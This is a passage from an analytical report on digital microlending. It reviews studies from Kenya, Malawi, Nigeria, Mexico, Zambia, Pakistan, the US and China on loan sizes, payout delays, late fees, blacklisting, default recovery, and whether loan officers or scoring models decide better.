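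Small first loans limit what the lender can lose on a new borrower, but the possible loss grows each time the lender raises the loan size. If the trader defaults on her first loan, the lender loses KSh 1,740. If she defaults on her fourth, it loses KSh 4,948 overall, after counting the fees from her first three loans and the cost of making all four.

### How borrowers respond to a larger loan

The lender Carlson studied started people at $10 or less, offered up to $500 and permanently shut out anyone who defaulted. It often changed its rules without telling customers, and Carlson used two of these changes to estimate how loan size affects repayment.

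For a few months around the start of 2016, the lender offered $10 loans to new applicants who scored above a threshold and $5 loans to the rest. People just above and just below the threshold were very similar, so any sudden difference in their default rates should come from the size of the loan. Doubling the first loan raised default on it by 6 to 8 percentage points, at a time when new borrowers' average default rate was 17.7%. It didn't change the share who eventually defaulted, because enough of the people who started with $5 defaulted on later loans to close the gap.

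The lender also changed how punctual borrowers had to be to move from $10 to $20. Moderately punctual borrowers got $20 in some weeks and another $10 in others, while the most punctual got $20 throughout. Carlson compared how the two groups' default rates changed with the rule. Doubling the second loan cut default on that loan by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of about 5%. However, it raised the share of borrowers who eventually defaulted by 8.6 points, from an average of 51%. These borrowers didn't take more loans, but they reached larger ones before they stopped paying.

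Carlson's explanation is that people whose limit has just gone up expect it to rise again, so they repay to get the next increase. This fits the finding that the reduction in default on the second loan came from borrowers who took that loan within a day of repaying the first. But people might also borrow again that quickly because they are too short of money to go a day without the loan, and Carlson allows that some may simply need a larger sum. In 76% of defaults the borrower had repaid nothing. Carlson takes this as a sign that many chose to walk away, but a borrower who had lost her whole income would also have repaid nothing.

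Whichever explanation is right, a lender that raises limits and checks only the next loan may see default fall and conclude that the increase was safe. The lender needs to follow the same borrowers through their later loans. *How Borrowers Respond to Dynamic Incentives?* reports the same contrast between first-time and repeat borrowers, but it appears to be a later version of Carlson's paper, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. The customers of the lender studied all had smartphones, and more than half of those surveyed had a university degree, so market traders who borrow through a text menu may respond differently.

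Carlson also used the data to simulate different loan ladders. The most profitable one started at $10, the largest first loan considered, and made each loan about 1.5 times the last. Starting at $10 lost more money on first loans than starting lower, but it raised total profit. The lender's actual policy was very close to that ladder, and half of its borrowers eventually defaulted.

A lender can also reward repayment with a cheaper loan instead of a larger one. In South Africa, Karlan and Zinman worked with a lender that mailed 58,000 loan offers and promised some borrowers, chosen at random, cheaper future loans if they stayed in good standing. According to Carlson, a discount of one percentage point on the next loan cut default by 13% to 21%. Those weren't mobile loans, but a mobile lender could try the same thing. It could lower the trader's fee after three good repayments and keep her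 limit at KSh 4,500 unless she asks for more and her account shows enough money coming in.

### What happens when the money arrives later

Lenders can choose to delay payout, though they usually present instant payout as a feature of the technology. *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) uses records from an online lender in Mexico to study how a delay affects repayment. The lender made loans of US$75 to US$150 for 7 to 30 days and paid them into bank accounts. After loans were approved and processed, an employee sent them to the bank in batches two to four times a day. Customers didn't know about the batches, so whether a loan just made one or just missed it was largely a matter of chance.

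The records didn't show when each batch closed. The researchers grouped loans by payout time, estimated each batch's closing time from its last application, and left out applications from the 20 minutes after that, because these included too many slow cases. That left 11,512 loans made between November 2018 and May 2019. About 27% were still unpaid in November 2019, more than five months after the last payout, and the study counts these as defaults.

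Missing a batch roughly doubled the wait, adding almost 10 hours. It also raised repayment by 5.6 percentage points, which cut defaults by 21%, though the true effect on repayment could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. For first-time loans alone, the effect was similar in size but not statistically significant. In a simple comparison of fast and slow loans, however, the slower loans had worse repayment, perhaps because problem applications take longer to process.

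Burlando and colleagues considered several reasons why a delay might help:

- **Bad risks might have cancelled while they waited.** This is unlikely, because customers rarely cancelled and those who missed a batch were no more likely to do so.
- **Borrowers might have had time to reconsider, or to talk to a partner.** The researchers favour this explanation. The gains came mainly from married borrowers whose money arrived the next day instead of the same day.
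- **The chance to spend the money might have passed.** If someone wanted to place a bet that evening, the money could still be there when the loan fell due.
- **Borrowers might have found the money elsewhere.** A second loan could have helped them repay this one while leaving them deeper in debt. The researchers couldn't rule this out.
- **The delay might have discouraged people who planned to default.** The effect wasn't concentrated among people who borrowed again quickly, as this explanation would suggest.

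The evidence about married borrowers is suggestive at best, because it comes from splitting an already imprecise result into small groups. But the explanation matters a good deal to borrowers. The delay helps a couple who decide against a bad purchase, but it may hurt a woman who turns to a second lender to pay a hospital, even though both count as successful repayments.

The benefit to the lender is easier to calculate. Counting only one loan, the invented lender loses KSh 30 on average by lending to a borrower with a 10% risk of default. If a delay cut her risk by 21%, to 7.9%, she would fall below the 8.4% cut-off and the lender would earn KSh 10 on average. Burlando and colleagues found no sign that customers whose payouts were delayed borrowed less often afterwards, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate drop.

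The full 21% probably would not carry over to mobile-money loans in Kenya. The study compared a wait of about 10 hours with one of about 20, so it doesn't show what happens when a lender replaces a wait of minutes with one of hours. Borrowers in the study also didn't expect the delay. If a Kenyan lender announced a one-day wait, some customers would go to a faster competitor, and those who stayed might be a different mix of people. Some customers might also go to a moneylender. Innovations for Poverty Action lists quick payout among the features that mobile credit shares with informal loans, which usually cost more.

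The argument for instant payout is strongest in an emergency. A mother who needs a clinic deposit at two in the morning can't use money that arrives at noon. More than 70% of the borrowers whom Carlson's lender surveyed said they used their loans for needs such as emergencies and unexpected expenses. A study of M-Shwari that Park and colleagues review also found that the loans helped households cope with unexpected losses of income. That study compared people on either side of the qualifying score, so it measured the value of having the loan at all and didn't test whether a loan that arrived the next day would have helped as much.

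A lender can pay out part of a loan at once and the rest later. When the trader's limit rises from KSh 2,000 to KSh 3,000, the lender could send the first KSh 2,000 immediately and the other KSh 1,000 the next morning, if she still wants it. She would have some money for an emergency and a night to think about the larger debt. The Mexican study didn't test this arrangement, but a lender could test it on a random selection of repeat borrowers. The lender should also call a sample of them to ask whether they went without something urgent or borrowed elsewhere, because repayment records wouldn't show either.

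## Counting what errors cost borrowers

A lender can hurt an applicant through a wrongful approval (lending to someone who then can't repay) or a wrongful refusal (turning away someone who would have repaid).

Suppose the market trader borrows KSh 3,000 for stock and spends it on medicine when her child falls ill. She can't pay on the due date, so the lender adds a late fee and takes her next mobile-money deposits, which she needed for rent. It may then report her to a credit reference bureau and stop lending to her. If the lender had refused her the loan, she might have gone without the medicine or got the money from her sister at no cost.

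Researchers have measured some of these costs. For others there are only complaints and borrowers' own accounts.

| Error | Cost to the borrower | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approval | Late fees | Measured in loan records from Malawi |
| Wrongful approval | Deductions from the mobile-money account | Timing measured in Malawi, but not what borrowers then went without |
| Wrongful approval | Bad credit bureau record | Measured in a Kenyan survey, from borrowers' own answers |
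| Wrongful approval | Lost access to credit | Lenders' rules are known, but not the effect on borrowers' lives |
| Wrongful approval | Pressure from collectors | Mostly complaints; one experiment measured stress from text messages |
| Wrongful approval | Borrowing elsewhere to repay | Reported by borrowers; no average rise in other borrowing in Malawi or Nigeria |
| Wrongful refusal | Unmet emergency | Measured in Kenya and Nigeria, with different results |
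| Wrongful refusal | Missed stock | Mostly borrowers' own accounts of why they borrow |
| Wrongful refusal | Dearer informal credit | Prices measured in Malawi, changes in borrowing measured in Nigeria |

### Late fees and account deductions

Some of the most detailed figures on late fees come from Kutchova, the mobile-money loan in Malawi that made a profit despite its defaults. In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023) analysed every Kutchova loan from July 2019 to May 2020. The phone company Airtel offered the loans and a local bank funded them. Borrowers paid a 10% fee and had 15 days to repay, equivalent to simple interest of about 243% a year. Two-thirds of eligible customers could borrow only 1,000 kwacha (about US$1.40), enough to buy a kilo of rice.

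A borrower who missed the deadline owed another 12.5%, and another 10% after 15 more days. At worst, she had to pay back 1,325 kwacha on a loan of 1,000, plus about 80 kwacha if she had withdrawn the money as cash. Park and colleagues describe up to three late fees, but the loan records show only two. The loan was considered in default 30 days after the due date.

The study reports how many loans borrowers repaid on time, late, in part or never. It also reports how many of the late payers had the money in their accounts at the deadline.

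| What the borrower did | Loans in every 100 | Total fee |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid in full on time | 38 | 10% |
| Repaid in full within a day of the deadline | 12 | 22.5% |
| Repaid in full later than that | 35 | 22.5% or 32.5% |
| Repaid only part | 4 | Varies |
| Repaid nothing | 11 | None collected |

For the 12 loans repaid within a day of the deadline, the borrowers had enough money in their accounts but hadn't sent it, so these were not wrongful approvals. At the deadline, Airtel charged the late fee and then took the whole amount automatically. A borrower who was a few minutes late could pay 22.5% for 15 days' credit, about 548% a year. Better scoring wouldn't have prevented the late fee, but Airtel could have by taking the money just before the deadline.

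The 35 loans repaid later are harder to classify. The borrowers didn't have enough in their accounts on the due date but found the money eventually, and the records don't show whether they earned it, borrowed it or cut back on food. A lender that counts only defaults would treat all 35 as successes. Among borrowers, 46.5% paid late fees at least twice, and 16% paid the maximum at least twice.

The borrowers who paid the most in late fees tended to be younger and better educated, and most were not among the poorest. Brailovskaya and colleagues suggest that they borrowed for convenience without looking closely at the terms. A late fee on a US$1.40 loan may not matter much to such borrowers, but the same percentages on a KSh 10,000 loan would come to KSh 2,250.

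These fees were unusually high, so the amounts don't apply to every lender. The Nigerian app lender charged no late fee. Kutchova's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5% for every 15 days, but first-time borrowers learned the real figure from a text message the day before the loan was due. In an earlier version of the paper, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2021) calculated that the lender would have lost money if it had charged the advertised fee.

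An assessment of a lender should consider what its score predicts. The firm that scored Kutchova's customers gave each one a "predicted profitability" value. The researchers suspect that this value actually predicted repayment, but they note that the most profitable customers were those who paid late. A model trained on profit could therefore give higher scores to people who struggle to pay on time.

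### Explaining the fees to borrowers

Most Kutchova borrowers didn't know what they had agreed to. Only 29% of those surveyed knew the exact fee, and fewer than half knew that a late fee existed. Brailovskaya and colleagues tested whether teaching people the terms would help. They randomly divided 26,467 newly eligible customers into four groups:

- The lesson group got an automated phone lesson of about 15 minutes, in which a shopkeeper decides how to pay for stock, and three text messages about the terms.
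- The text group got only the messages.
- The reminder group got a three-minute call that mentioned Kutchova but explained nothing.
- The control group got nothing.

About half of the people offered the lesson took it. The share who knew that the initial fee was 10% rose by 17.9 percentage points, from 29.6%. The share who took a loan over the next nine months also rose, by 1.9 points from 40.6%. The share who defaulted at least once rose by 1.6 points, from 19.7%, because more people borrowed and they took more loans. Individual loans performed no worse than before.

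The short call didn't increase borrowing, so the lesson probably did more than remind people that the loan existed. About 65% of those who took the lesson and answered the follow-up questions said it made Kutchova seem cheaper than they had thought. The lesson used the published late fee of 2.5% because the researchers didn't yet know the real one. They doubt this explains the result, since most people hadn't known about any late fee. But someone who feared a large penalty might still have found 2.5% reassuring.

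The increases are small and somewhat uncertain. Before the experiment began, people in the lesson group were already 1.9 points more likely to have borrowed than people in the control group. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but it is as large as the effect they report on borrowing. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that a lender can make risky approvals safe by explaining the terms.

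On one day in July 2019, after Airtel apparently sent a mass advertising message, customers took out more than 2,000 loans, twice the usual number for a week. They were less likely to repay these loans, and the lender lost about 10% on them.

### What people do when they can't get the loan

Kutchova sometimes ran out of money and turned down customers who had already qualified. About 20% of the borrowers surveyed said this had happened to them. These refusals had nothing to do with the customers' risk, so their answers give some idea of how a wrongful refusal affects a borrower. Of those turned down, 48% gave up the expense or paid only part of it, 26% borrowed elsewhere and 15% used savings.

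People who borrowed elsewhere didn't necessarily pay more. Loans from friends and family cost an average of 6% a month, savings groups charged a little over 20% for about two months, and moneylenders charged about 36% for two months. Someone who needed 1,000 kwacha for two months would have paid 400 kwacha in fees on four Kutchova loans in a row, more than the moneylender's 360. For a two-week loan, Kutchova's 100 kwacha fee was probably lower than the moneylender's charge, unless he reduced it for early repayment. A refusal might therefore push a person towards more expensive credit, or towards a relative who charges less, if she has one.

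The Nigerian trial approved a random half of its applicants regardless of score. Björkegren and colleagues found that, among applicants the score would have refused, approval reduced an index of informal borrowing by 0.33 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from borrowing less from friends and family, with a small reduction in borrowing from moneylenders. Approval had no effect on borrowing from other digital lenders or banks, so these borrowers weren't, on average, taking new app loans to repay the old one, though some may have.

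The evidence on whether these loans help in emergencies is mixed. Björkegren and colleagues cite the M-Shwari study in Kenya, where people had held their loan accounts for at least 18 months. Those just above the qualifying score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to forgo some expense after a setback, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 points. The Nigerian trial found no such effect after about three months, but its estimate was too imprecise to contradict the Kenyan one. In Malawi, almost nobody used digital credit to cope with setbacks, which is unsurprising because the median setback that required money cost US$26. If a lender offers only US$1.40, its refusal can't be the main reason a family goes without hospital care.

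Researchers know less about the sales traders lose when they can't borrow to restock. In Nigeria, 42% of respondents said they borrowed for business, but access to loans had no significant effect on income. If a trader loses two days' sales because she can't restock, surveys of total income may be too imprecise to detect the loss.

### Do refused applicants gain from a loan?

Three studies compare people who got access to loans with similar people who didn't. In Malawi, Kutchova lent only to customers who scored at least 834, a cutoff it chose because its partner bank could fund only about 50,000 borrowers. Brailovskaya and colleagues compared people just above and just below that cutoff, using survey answers from about 4,000 people who scored between 827 and 842. Carlson used the same kind of comparison to study loan size.

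Crossing the cut-off raised the share who borrowed by 34 percentage points. The share who said they were satisfied with their financial well-being was 12 points higher just above the cut-off than just below it, where it was 55%. The loans had no clear effect on a broader index of financial security, on savings or on other debts. The study found no sign that access harmed people on average, but its estimates for savings and debt were too imprecise to rule out moderate harm.

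The 12-point gain is surprisingly large. About two-thirds of the people just above the cut-off never borrowed. If only the borrowers became more satisfied, their satisfaction rose by about 35 points because of loans that totalled less than US$6 over nine months. Some people may have felt more secure knowing they could borrow. Chance may also explain part of the gain, because it was the only clear one among several outcomes. The finding is also weak evidence about high-risk applicants, because people near this cut-off scored better than nine in ten of the customers assessed.

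The Nigerian trial included applicants with much lower scores. Among applicants whom the score would have refused, approval raised the share who took any loan by 37 percentage points and borrowing from the lender by about US$30 on average. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 1,618 people about three months after they applied. The subjective well-being of those approved was 0.281 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the improvement came from answers to a standard questionnaire on depression. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), again finds no significant effect on income, spending, resilience or women's economic empowerment, and rules out large effects in either direction. Offering people a larger first loan didn't improve their well-being.

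That gain is also surprising because it exceeds the average effect of cash transfers and anti-poverty programmes that cost many times more. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a little money may help a great deal when it arrives at the right moment, and that borrowers may have felt better because they didn't have to ask their families. But the survey covered only 3.4% of the 46,937 people in the trial. They had to reply to a text message to take part, and people hiding from a debt may have been less willing to reply. The researchers adjusted for a slightly lower response rate among those approved automatically, but they couldn't know how those who didn't reply felt.

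At the time of the survey, borrowers had not yet repaid 46% of the credit they had received. Some respondents had therefore benefited from the money but had not yet felt the effects of repaying it or failing to repay it.

### The Kenyan study and its missing defaulters

Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, report much wider gains in Kenya. From April 2018, a large app lender approved a small random selection of applicants it would otherwise have refused because of their credit scores. The Standard identifies the lender as Tala in *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income*. The approved borrowers in the study took an average of 4.5 loans over about five months. The loans averaged KSh 3,675 and cost 15% for about 27 days.

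The lender recorded applicants' phone data, income and employment only when they applied, so the researchers could measure changes only in people who applied again. They matched 5,023 approved borrowers with 4,352 refused applicants who had similar scores and had applied at about the same times, using some refused applicants more than once.

A second sample came from data that the lender's app collected every month. People didn't have to reapply to be included, but they had to keep the app on their phones. The table shows how much approved borrowers gained relative to refused applicants.

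| Measure | People who reapplied (5,023 pairs) | People who kept the app (10,155 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum mentioned in incoming text messages | +14.9% | +24.1% |
| M-Pesa balance | +8.2% | +4.4% |
| Phone masts passed in 30 days | +63.6% | +39.1% |
| Cities visited in 30 days | +9.4% | +4.6% |
| Monthly income | +20.8% | Not measured |
| Likelihood of being employed or self-employed | +23.5% | Not measured |

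The lender chose at random whom to approve, but the researchers couldn't follow everyone it approved. Borrowers who defaulted couldn't apply again, so the main sample leaves out the people whom a wrongful approval would have hurt.

If defaulters are missing from the data, loans could appear to raise incomes when they don't. Suppose 100 approved applicants and 100 refused ones all earn KSh 20,000 a month, and the loans change nobody's income. Over the next few months, 25 people in each group lose half their income. The 25 approved borrowers default and drop out of the data, leaving 75 who still earn KSh 20,000. If all 100 refused applicants reapply, their average income is KSh 17,500, so the approved group appears to earn 14% more.

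The app data reduces this problem, because a defaulter could remain in the sample. But a borrower who has lost access to the lender has little reason to keep its app. Both samples also leave out refused applicants who later got a loan from the same lender, and these may be the ones whose circumstances improved. Leaving them out would make refusal look worse than it was.

Text messages and travel are also indirect measures of well-being. The researchers excluded messages from the lender, but the sums mentioned in the remaining messages could still rise if a borrower took loans from other companies. The study is useful evidence that approved borrowers who stayed with the lender did well, but the 20.8% gain in income is a poor estimate of what would happen if a lender approved everyone it now refuses.

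### What an average gain leaves out

The Malawian and Nigerian studies included defaulters, but their averages can still hide harm to some borrowers. Suppose 77 of 100 borrowers repay and 23 default, the same proportions as among the Nigerian borrowers. If well-being rises by 0.50 standard deviations for each repayer and falls by 0.45 for each defaulter, the average gain is 0.28, about the same as in the Nigerian trial. The average would also be 0.28 if everyone gained equally, so the trial's result is consistent with both cases.

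A borrower who never repays a loan keeps the money, so she may be better off if the only penalty is that the lender won't lend to her again. Part of the average gain could come from people who didn't repay, which would make the loans look better for borrowers, although no lender could continue on those terms.

The average gain covers everyone the lender would have refused, including people it was right to refuse, so it doesn't measure the harm from a wrongful refusal. Björkegren and colleagues found signs of larger gains among people with lower scores, but the differences weren't statistically significant. If they are real, refusal may do the most harm to the applicants most likely to default.

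A lender can estimate whether approval helps or hurts borrowers by comparing approved and refused applicants within the same narrow band of predicted risk. It can't compare defaulters with refused applicants, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have defaulted. If approval helps people with a predicted risk of 10% but hurts those at 30%, the cut-off should lie between the two. The lender would need to contact everyone in the random sample, including people who have defaulted or deleted the app, and interview them again after a year. Three months is too short, because a 28-day loan that goes wrong may not lead to a bureau record or a refused bank loan until later.

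The comparison also depends on the size of the harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the riskiest fifth contained 308 people who would default and 1,692 who would repay. Approving them all would help borrowers overall if the average default did less than 5.5 times as much harm as the average repaid loan did good. If avoiding a missed week of stock were worth KSh 500 to each repayer, the limit would be a loss of about KSh 2,750 per defaulter. A small late fee falls below that limit, but years without access to bank credit could easily exceed it.

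### Bad records and collectors

In Kenya, defaulting on a loan could affect a borrower's dealings with other lenders. Johnen, Parlasca and Mußhoff, in *Promises and pitfalls of digital credit* (2021), used a national household survey from late 2018. Of the adults surveyed, 2,194 had used a loan in the previous year from a digital lender, a conventional bank or government scheme, or a semi-formal lender such as a microfinance institution or savings cooperative. Respondents said whether they had defaulted and whether a lender had reported them to a credit reference bureau, which Kenyans call blacklisting.

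| Type of credit | Borrowers who defaulted | Defaults reported to a bureau | Borrowers blacklisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 13.8% | 38.4% | 5.3% |
| Formal | 6.4% | 22.7% | 1.4% |
| Semi-formal | 7.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Digital loans accounted for 90% of blacklistings. They had more borrowers and higher default rates, and digital lenders reported a larger share of the defaults. The figures are self-reported, and the researchers expect that some respondents hid a default out of embarrassment. The paper doesn't give the number of days overdue that counted as default.

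A blacklisted borrower typically had to repay every debt on her record and then buy a clearance certificate for about US$20. The certificate fee was about two-thirds of the trader's loan at the exchange rate of the time. Until then, banks and savings cooperatives could turn her away because of one small debt.

Borrowers who repaid didn't gain as much from reporting as defaulters lost. Johnen and colleagues argue that digital lenders had good reason to report defaults, because doing so frightened borrowers into paying, but little reason to tell competitors about good customers. They found no sign that digital loans had helped many people move on to bank credit. The app lender in Chen and colleagues' study gives another reason for not reporting good customers, which is that banks may be less willing to lend to someone with an outstanding digital loan. That lender also stopped reporting defaults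 in April 2020, when the central bank suspended negative reports on small loans during the pandemic.

The survey describes the market more than three years before Kenya began to license digital credit providers, so its rates shouldn't be taken as current. Compared with Malawi, they show how much the consequences of a default can vary with the rules. The same scoring mistake would have done more lasting harm to a Kenyan borrower in 2018 than to an Airtel customer in Malawi. Airtel threatened to report defaulters but, as far as Brailovskaya and colleagues could tell, had reported nobody by January 2023. A customer Airtel shut out could buy a new SIM card and build up another six months of transactions, though identity checks might prevent this.

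Much less is known about the harm done by collectors. Complaints about abusive debt collection helped lead Kenya to regulate app lenders. Some collectors tell a borrower's friends and family about her debt, though Chen and colleagues write that the lender they studied doesn't do this. None of the three welfare studies measured how often collectors shame or threaten people, or how it affects them. A lender can call a random sample of overdue borrowers and ask who has contacted them, how often and what was said.

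### Helping people who have already defaulted

A lender can limit the harm of a wrongful approval by giving the borrower a realistic way to recover. In *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with a digital lender's customers whose loans were 90 to 150 days overdue. The trial took place in Zambia, according to Burlando's 2024 registration, *A Second Chance at Financial Inclusion*.

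The researchers randomly assigned borrowers to four groups. Everyone got the same number of text messages and a new due date four weeks away. One group could repay in four weekly instalments, a second was told they could borrow again if they repaid, and a third got both offers. The fourth, the comparison group, got ordinary reminders.

Of the borrowers offered a payment plan, 25% paid something, compared with 16% in the comparison group. They were also 41% more likely to clear the whole debt during the programme. The promise of future credit had little effect, with or without the plan. Ordinary reminders also helped, accounting for up to 69% of the difference in full repayment between borrowers offered a plan and similar borrowers whom nobody contacted.

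The experiment offers some evidence on whether borrowers default because they can't repay or because they choose not to, a question the researchers asked in their original plan, *A Second Chance at Financial Inclusion* (2022). If most had the money and were choosing not to pay, the promise of another loan should have persuaded more of them to pay. The promise was new information to many, since 59% had believed that late repayment would permanently bar them from borrowing. Instalments brought in more payments even though they didn't reduce the debt, which suggests that at least some borrowers wanted to pay but couldn't find the whole sum at once. The other 75% paid nothing even with an instalment plan, and the result doesn't show how many of them were unable to pay.

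The payment plans restored borrowers' access to credit but didn't otherwise improve their welfare. The messages about future loans may even have increased borrowers' stress and made them feel less financially secure, perhaps by reminding them of what they had lost. A lender that looked only at repayments would have seen that the messages were cheap and had little effect, and might have kept sending them.

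About 80% of the people who cleared their debts took another loan from the same lender. Those who had been offered a payment plan repaid around 80% of these new loans. That is a good result for people who had been at least three months overdue, but about one in five loans still went unpaid. A lender that lends to such borrowers again should start them with a small loan again, and offer instalments as soon as they fall behind instead of waiting 90 days.

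## Finding out whether a loan officer would decide better

A lender can't tell from a model's performance alone whether a loan officer would decide better, because a weak model may still be the best option the lender can afford, and a strong one may miss things that a person would notice. The lender's own records usually don't settle the question either, because officers and software tend to handle different applicants. The lender needs an experiment, or a situation in which something close to chance determined whether an officer or the software handled each application.

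The main reason to expect a loan officer to decide better is that an officer can learn things about an applicant that no record holds, called soft information. For example, the market trader might explain that last month's large deposit was her brother's money, or hesitate when the officer asks about other debts. Hard information, such as an account balance or the date of a late payment, is on record in a form that everyone reads the same way.

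Staff can turn some soft information into data. *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) describes how a loan officer in Colombia might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. The officer records the estimate as a number, though nobody else can easily check it. The bank in the study, BancaMia, also asked officers to rate how well applicants knew their business, and used such ratings in its credit score. Software can therefore use officers' impressions, but only if the lender pays staff to visit applicants.

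### Officers and models deciding separately

The largest experiment took place at an American company that buys car loans from dealers. From the end of 2012, it randomly assigned either an employee or software to decide whether to bid for each loan and on what terms. *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared the roughly 140,000 resulting loans, about half from each. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often, a fall of 1.6 percentage points from 23.5%. The researchers don't state how many days overdue a loan had to be to count as a default. The published version, *Rise of the Machines*, reports the same differences.

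Employees and software did about equally well on safe, simple loans. The software's advantage was largest in difficult cases, where one might expect human judgement to help most. It earned 20.8% more than employees on loans to borrowers with low credit scores, heavy debts and a past bankruptcy.

The employees' pay may explain part of the gap. They earned commission and had to compete with three to ten other lenders for each loan, so they had a reason to offer cheap terms. For risky borrowers, the company restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and the employees' loans bunched at exactly that limit. Their loans at the limit defaulted 40.2% more often than the software's. An officer on a fixed salary might not make the same mistakes.

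The company randomly assigned applications to software or employees, but the researchers saw only those that became loans with the company. These may have differed between the two groups, which makes the comparison less direct. The loans were also unlike small mobile-money loans, since they averaged about US$17,800 over nearly six years and the lender could repossess the car.

An experiment in Pakistan is much closer to mobile lending. In *Algorithms & Credit Outcomes*, Kisat (2020) registered a trial with a digital lender that decides within 15 minutes. Loan officers from a microfinance bank would judge old applications to this lender, believing that their approvals would release real money. The outcomes were already known, even for many people with poor scores, because the lender had once approved a random 60% to 65% of the applicants its algorithm would have refused.

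The registry entry contains no results, but Kisat later reported some in the abstract for a seminar at Princeton University. When officers and the algorithm judged the same applications without names or other identifying details, the algorithm's decisions led to 17% less default than the officers' did. The trial plan lists four definitions of default, from more than 8 to more than 365 days overdue, and it is unclear from the abstract which one this figure uses. The plan also called for two-thirds of its 5,172 applications to come from women and from men in two marginalised provinces, so the result might differ for the lender's usual applicants.

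The Pakistani officers worked from an application form on a screen and didn't meet or call anyone. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the value of soft information, but good evidence about the cheapest kind of review, in which an employee reviews the same data the software used.

In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) tried to separate the two kinds of information using more than 30,000 loans, averaging about US$8,000, from a Chinese small-business lender. Field staff collected accounts and photographs, and officers at headquarters could phone the borrower before choosing the loan size. Liu trained a model on some of the loans and calculated that, on the rest, giving larger loans to the borrowers it rated safest would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

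That figure may be too high, because Liu split the loans at random instead of testing the model on later ones. The calculation also can't show how a borrower would have handled a larger loan than she got.

Liu's analysis of the officers' decisions is more useful. In the model, 147 variables strongly predicted repayment, but individual officers relied on only 25 to 56. Striking figures appeared in the accounts of 28.1% of defaulters and 15.8% of other borrowers, but officers who saw one cut the loan size by more than the risk justified. Yet the part of their decisions that the records couldn't explain also predicted repayment. Liu attributes this to soft information, mostly from phone calls. The officers gathered more of this information after seeing a striking figure.

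At least one comparison favours loan officers. A World Economic Forum article (2014) describes officers who chose the size of loans such as a 24-month loan at 48% a year. The average officer earned more per loan than an algorithm using only hard information, though some officers earned less. The algorithm had more than 700 facts about each borrower and, according to the article, its designer fitted it to the borrowers' actual repayments, which no lender could know in advance. Liu found the opposite in a similar task, so whether an officer would decide better probably depends on the lender, its officers and the quality of the algorithm.

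### Scoring in half of a bank's branches

Gietzen (2017), in *Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment*, studied an African bank that compared a whole scoring system with the loan officer visits it would replace. In May 2015, the bank introduced scoring at a randomly chosen half of its 28 branches. At the others, officers continued to visit each business and present the case to a committee. After four months, the bank moved every branch to scoring. Loans during the trial averaged about US$600 and ran for about nine months.

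The system used credit bureau data. It recommended accepting about 65% of applications and refusing about 15%, and it sent the remaining 20% to officers for the usual visit. Staff could overrule it with a manager's signature, so this was exception review with overrides rather than full automation.

At the scoring branches, 24.8% of borrowers fell more than 30 days behind at some point, against 21.6% at the others. The gap was not statistically significant, but with so few branches, the result is consistent with scoring being anywhere from about 3 points better to 9 points worse. The trial therefore doesn't establish that scoring was as accurate as the visits. Scoring also raised the refusal rate by 6 points.

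Gietzen also had the system's recommendations for the officer branches, though nobody there saw them. The table covers only applications the system recommended refusing.

| | Officer branches | Scoring branches |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,728 | 1,735 |
| Refused by staff | 11% | 37% |
| Approved borrowers ever more than 30 days late | 27.3% | 27.1% |

Staff at the scoring branches refused over three times as many of these applicants, but the ones they approved repaid no better. The extra applicants they refused therefore can't have been mainly the worst risks. If 27% of those extra applicants would also have paid late, the bank turned away nearly three good payers for each late one.

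Some overrides were clearly correct. The credit bureau sometimes listed a repaid loan as unpaid, and an officer who confirmed the repayment could approve the new loan. Other overrides came from officers who distrusted the computer or worried about their pay, which depended partly on how much they lent.

Gietzen estimates that scoring was profitable for loans from just under US$100, assuming it cut operating costs by 10%. On smaller loans, the bureau's charge of about US$2 per score used up the saving. On very large loans, the bank lost too much profit by refusing good borrowers. The lower limit comes from the price of the score, so it isn't evidence that officers judge tiny loans better. The invented mobile lender spends only KSh 40 per loan on all its checks, transfers and messages.

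### When an officer has the last word

At one Chinese lender, officers decided every loan from 2016 to 2020, and a model replaced them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why the lender brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses. Competition was also pushing it towards businesses for which soft information probably mattered more. Neither reason means that the model had predicted badly.

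The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer chosen at random then holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan (about US$22,000) |
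| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers appear to have earned the lender about 9% more than the model would have. But nobody made the loans the model recommended, so the researchers estimated the profit from those loans by assuming that borrowers would have used the same share of their limit and defaulted just as often. Most of the difference came from the officers' larger loans, and the estimate leaves out the officers' pay. The lender recovered its principal in almost every case, with methods that could include contacting a borrower's relatives, so there were too few real losses to test whether officers were better at predicting default.

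The average gain was only about 0.2% of the amount lent, and in about 43% of loans the officer's changes reduced profit. Chen, Cheng and colleagues looked for what separated good changes from bad ones:

- **Soft information helped.** Officers added more when their notes discussed the business's prospects, help from family, a referral by an existing client, or the reason for a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. Each such sign went with a gain of 0.2 to 0.5% of the amount lent.
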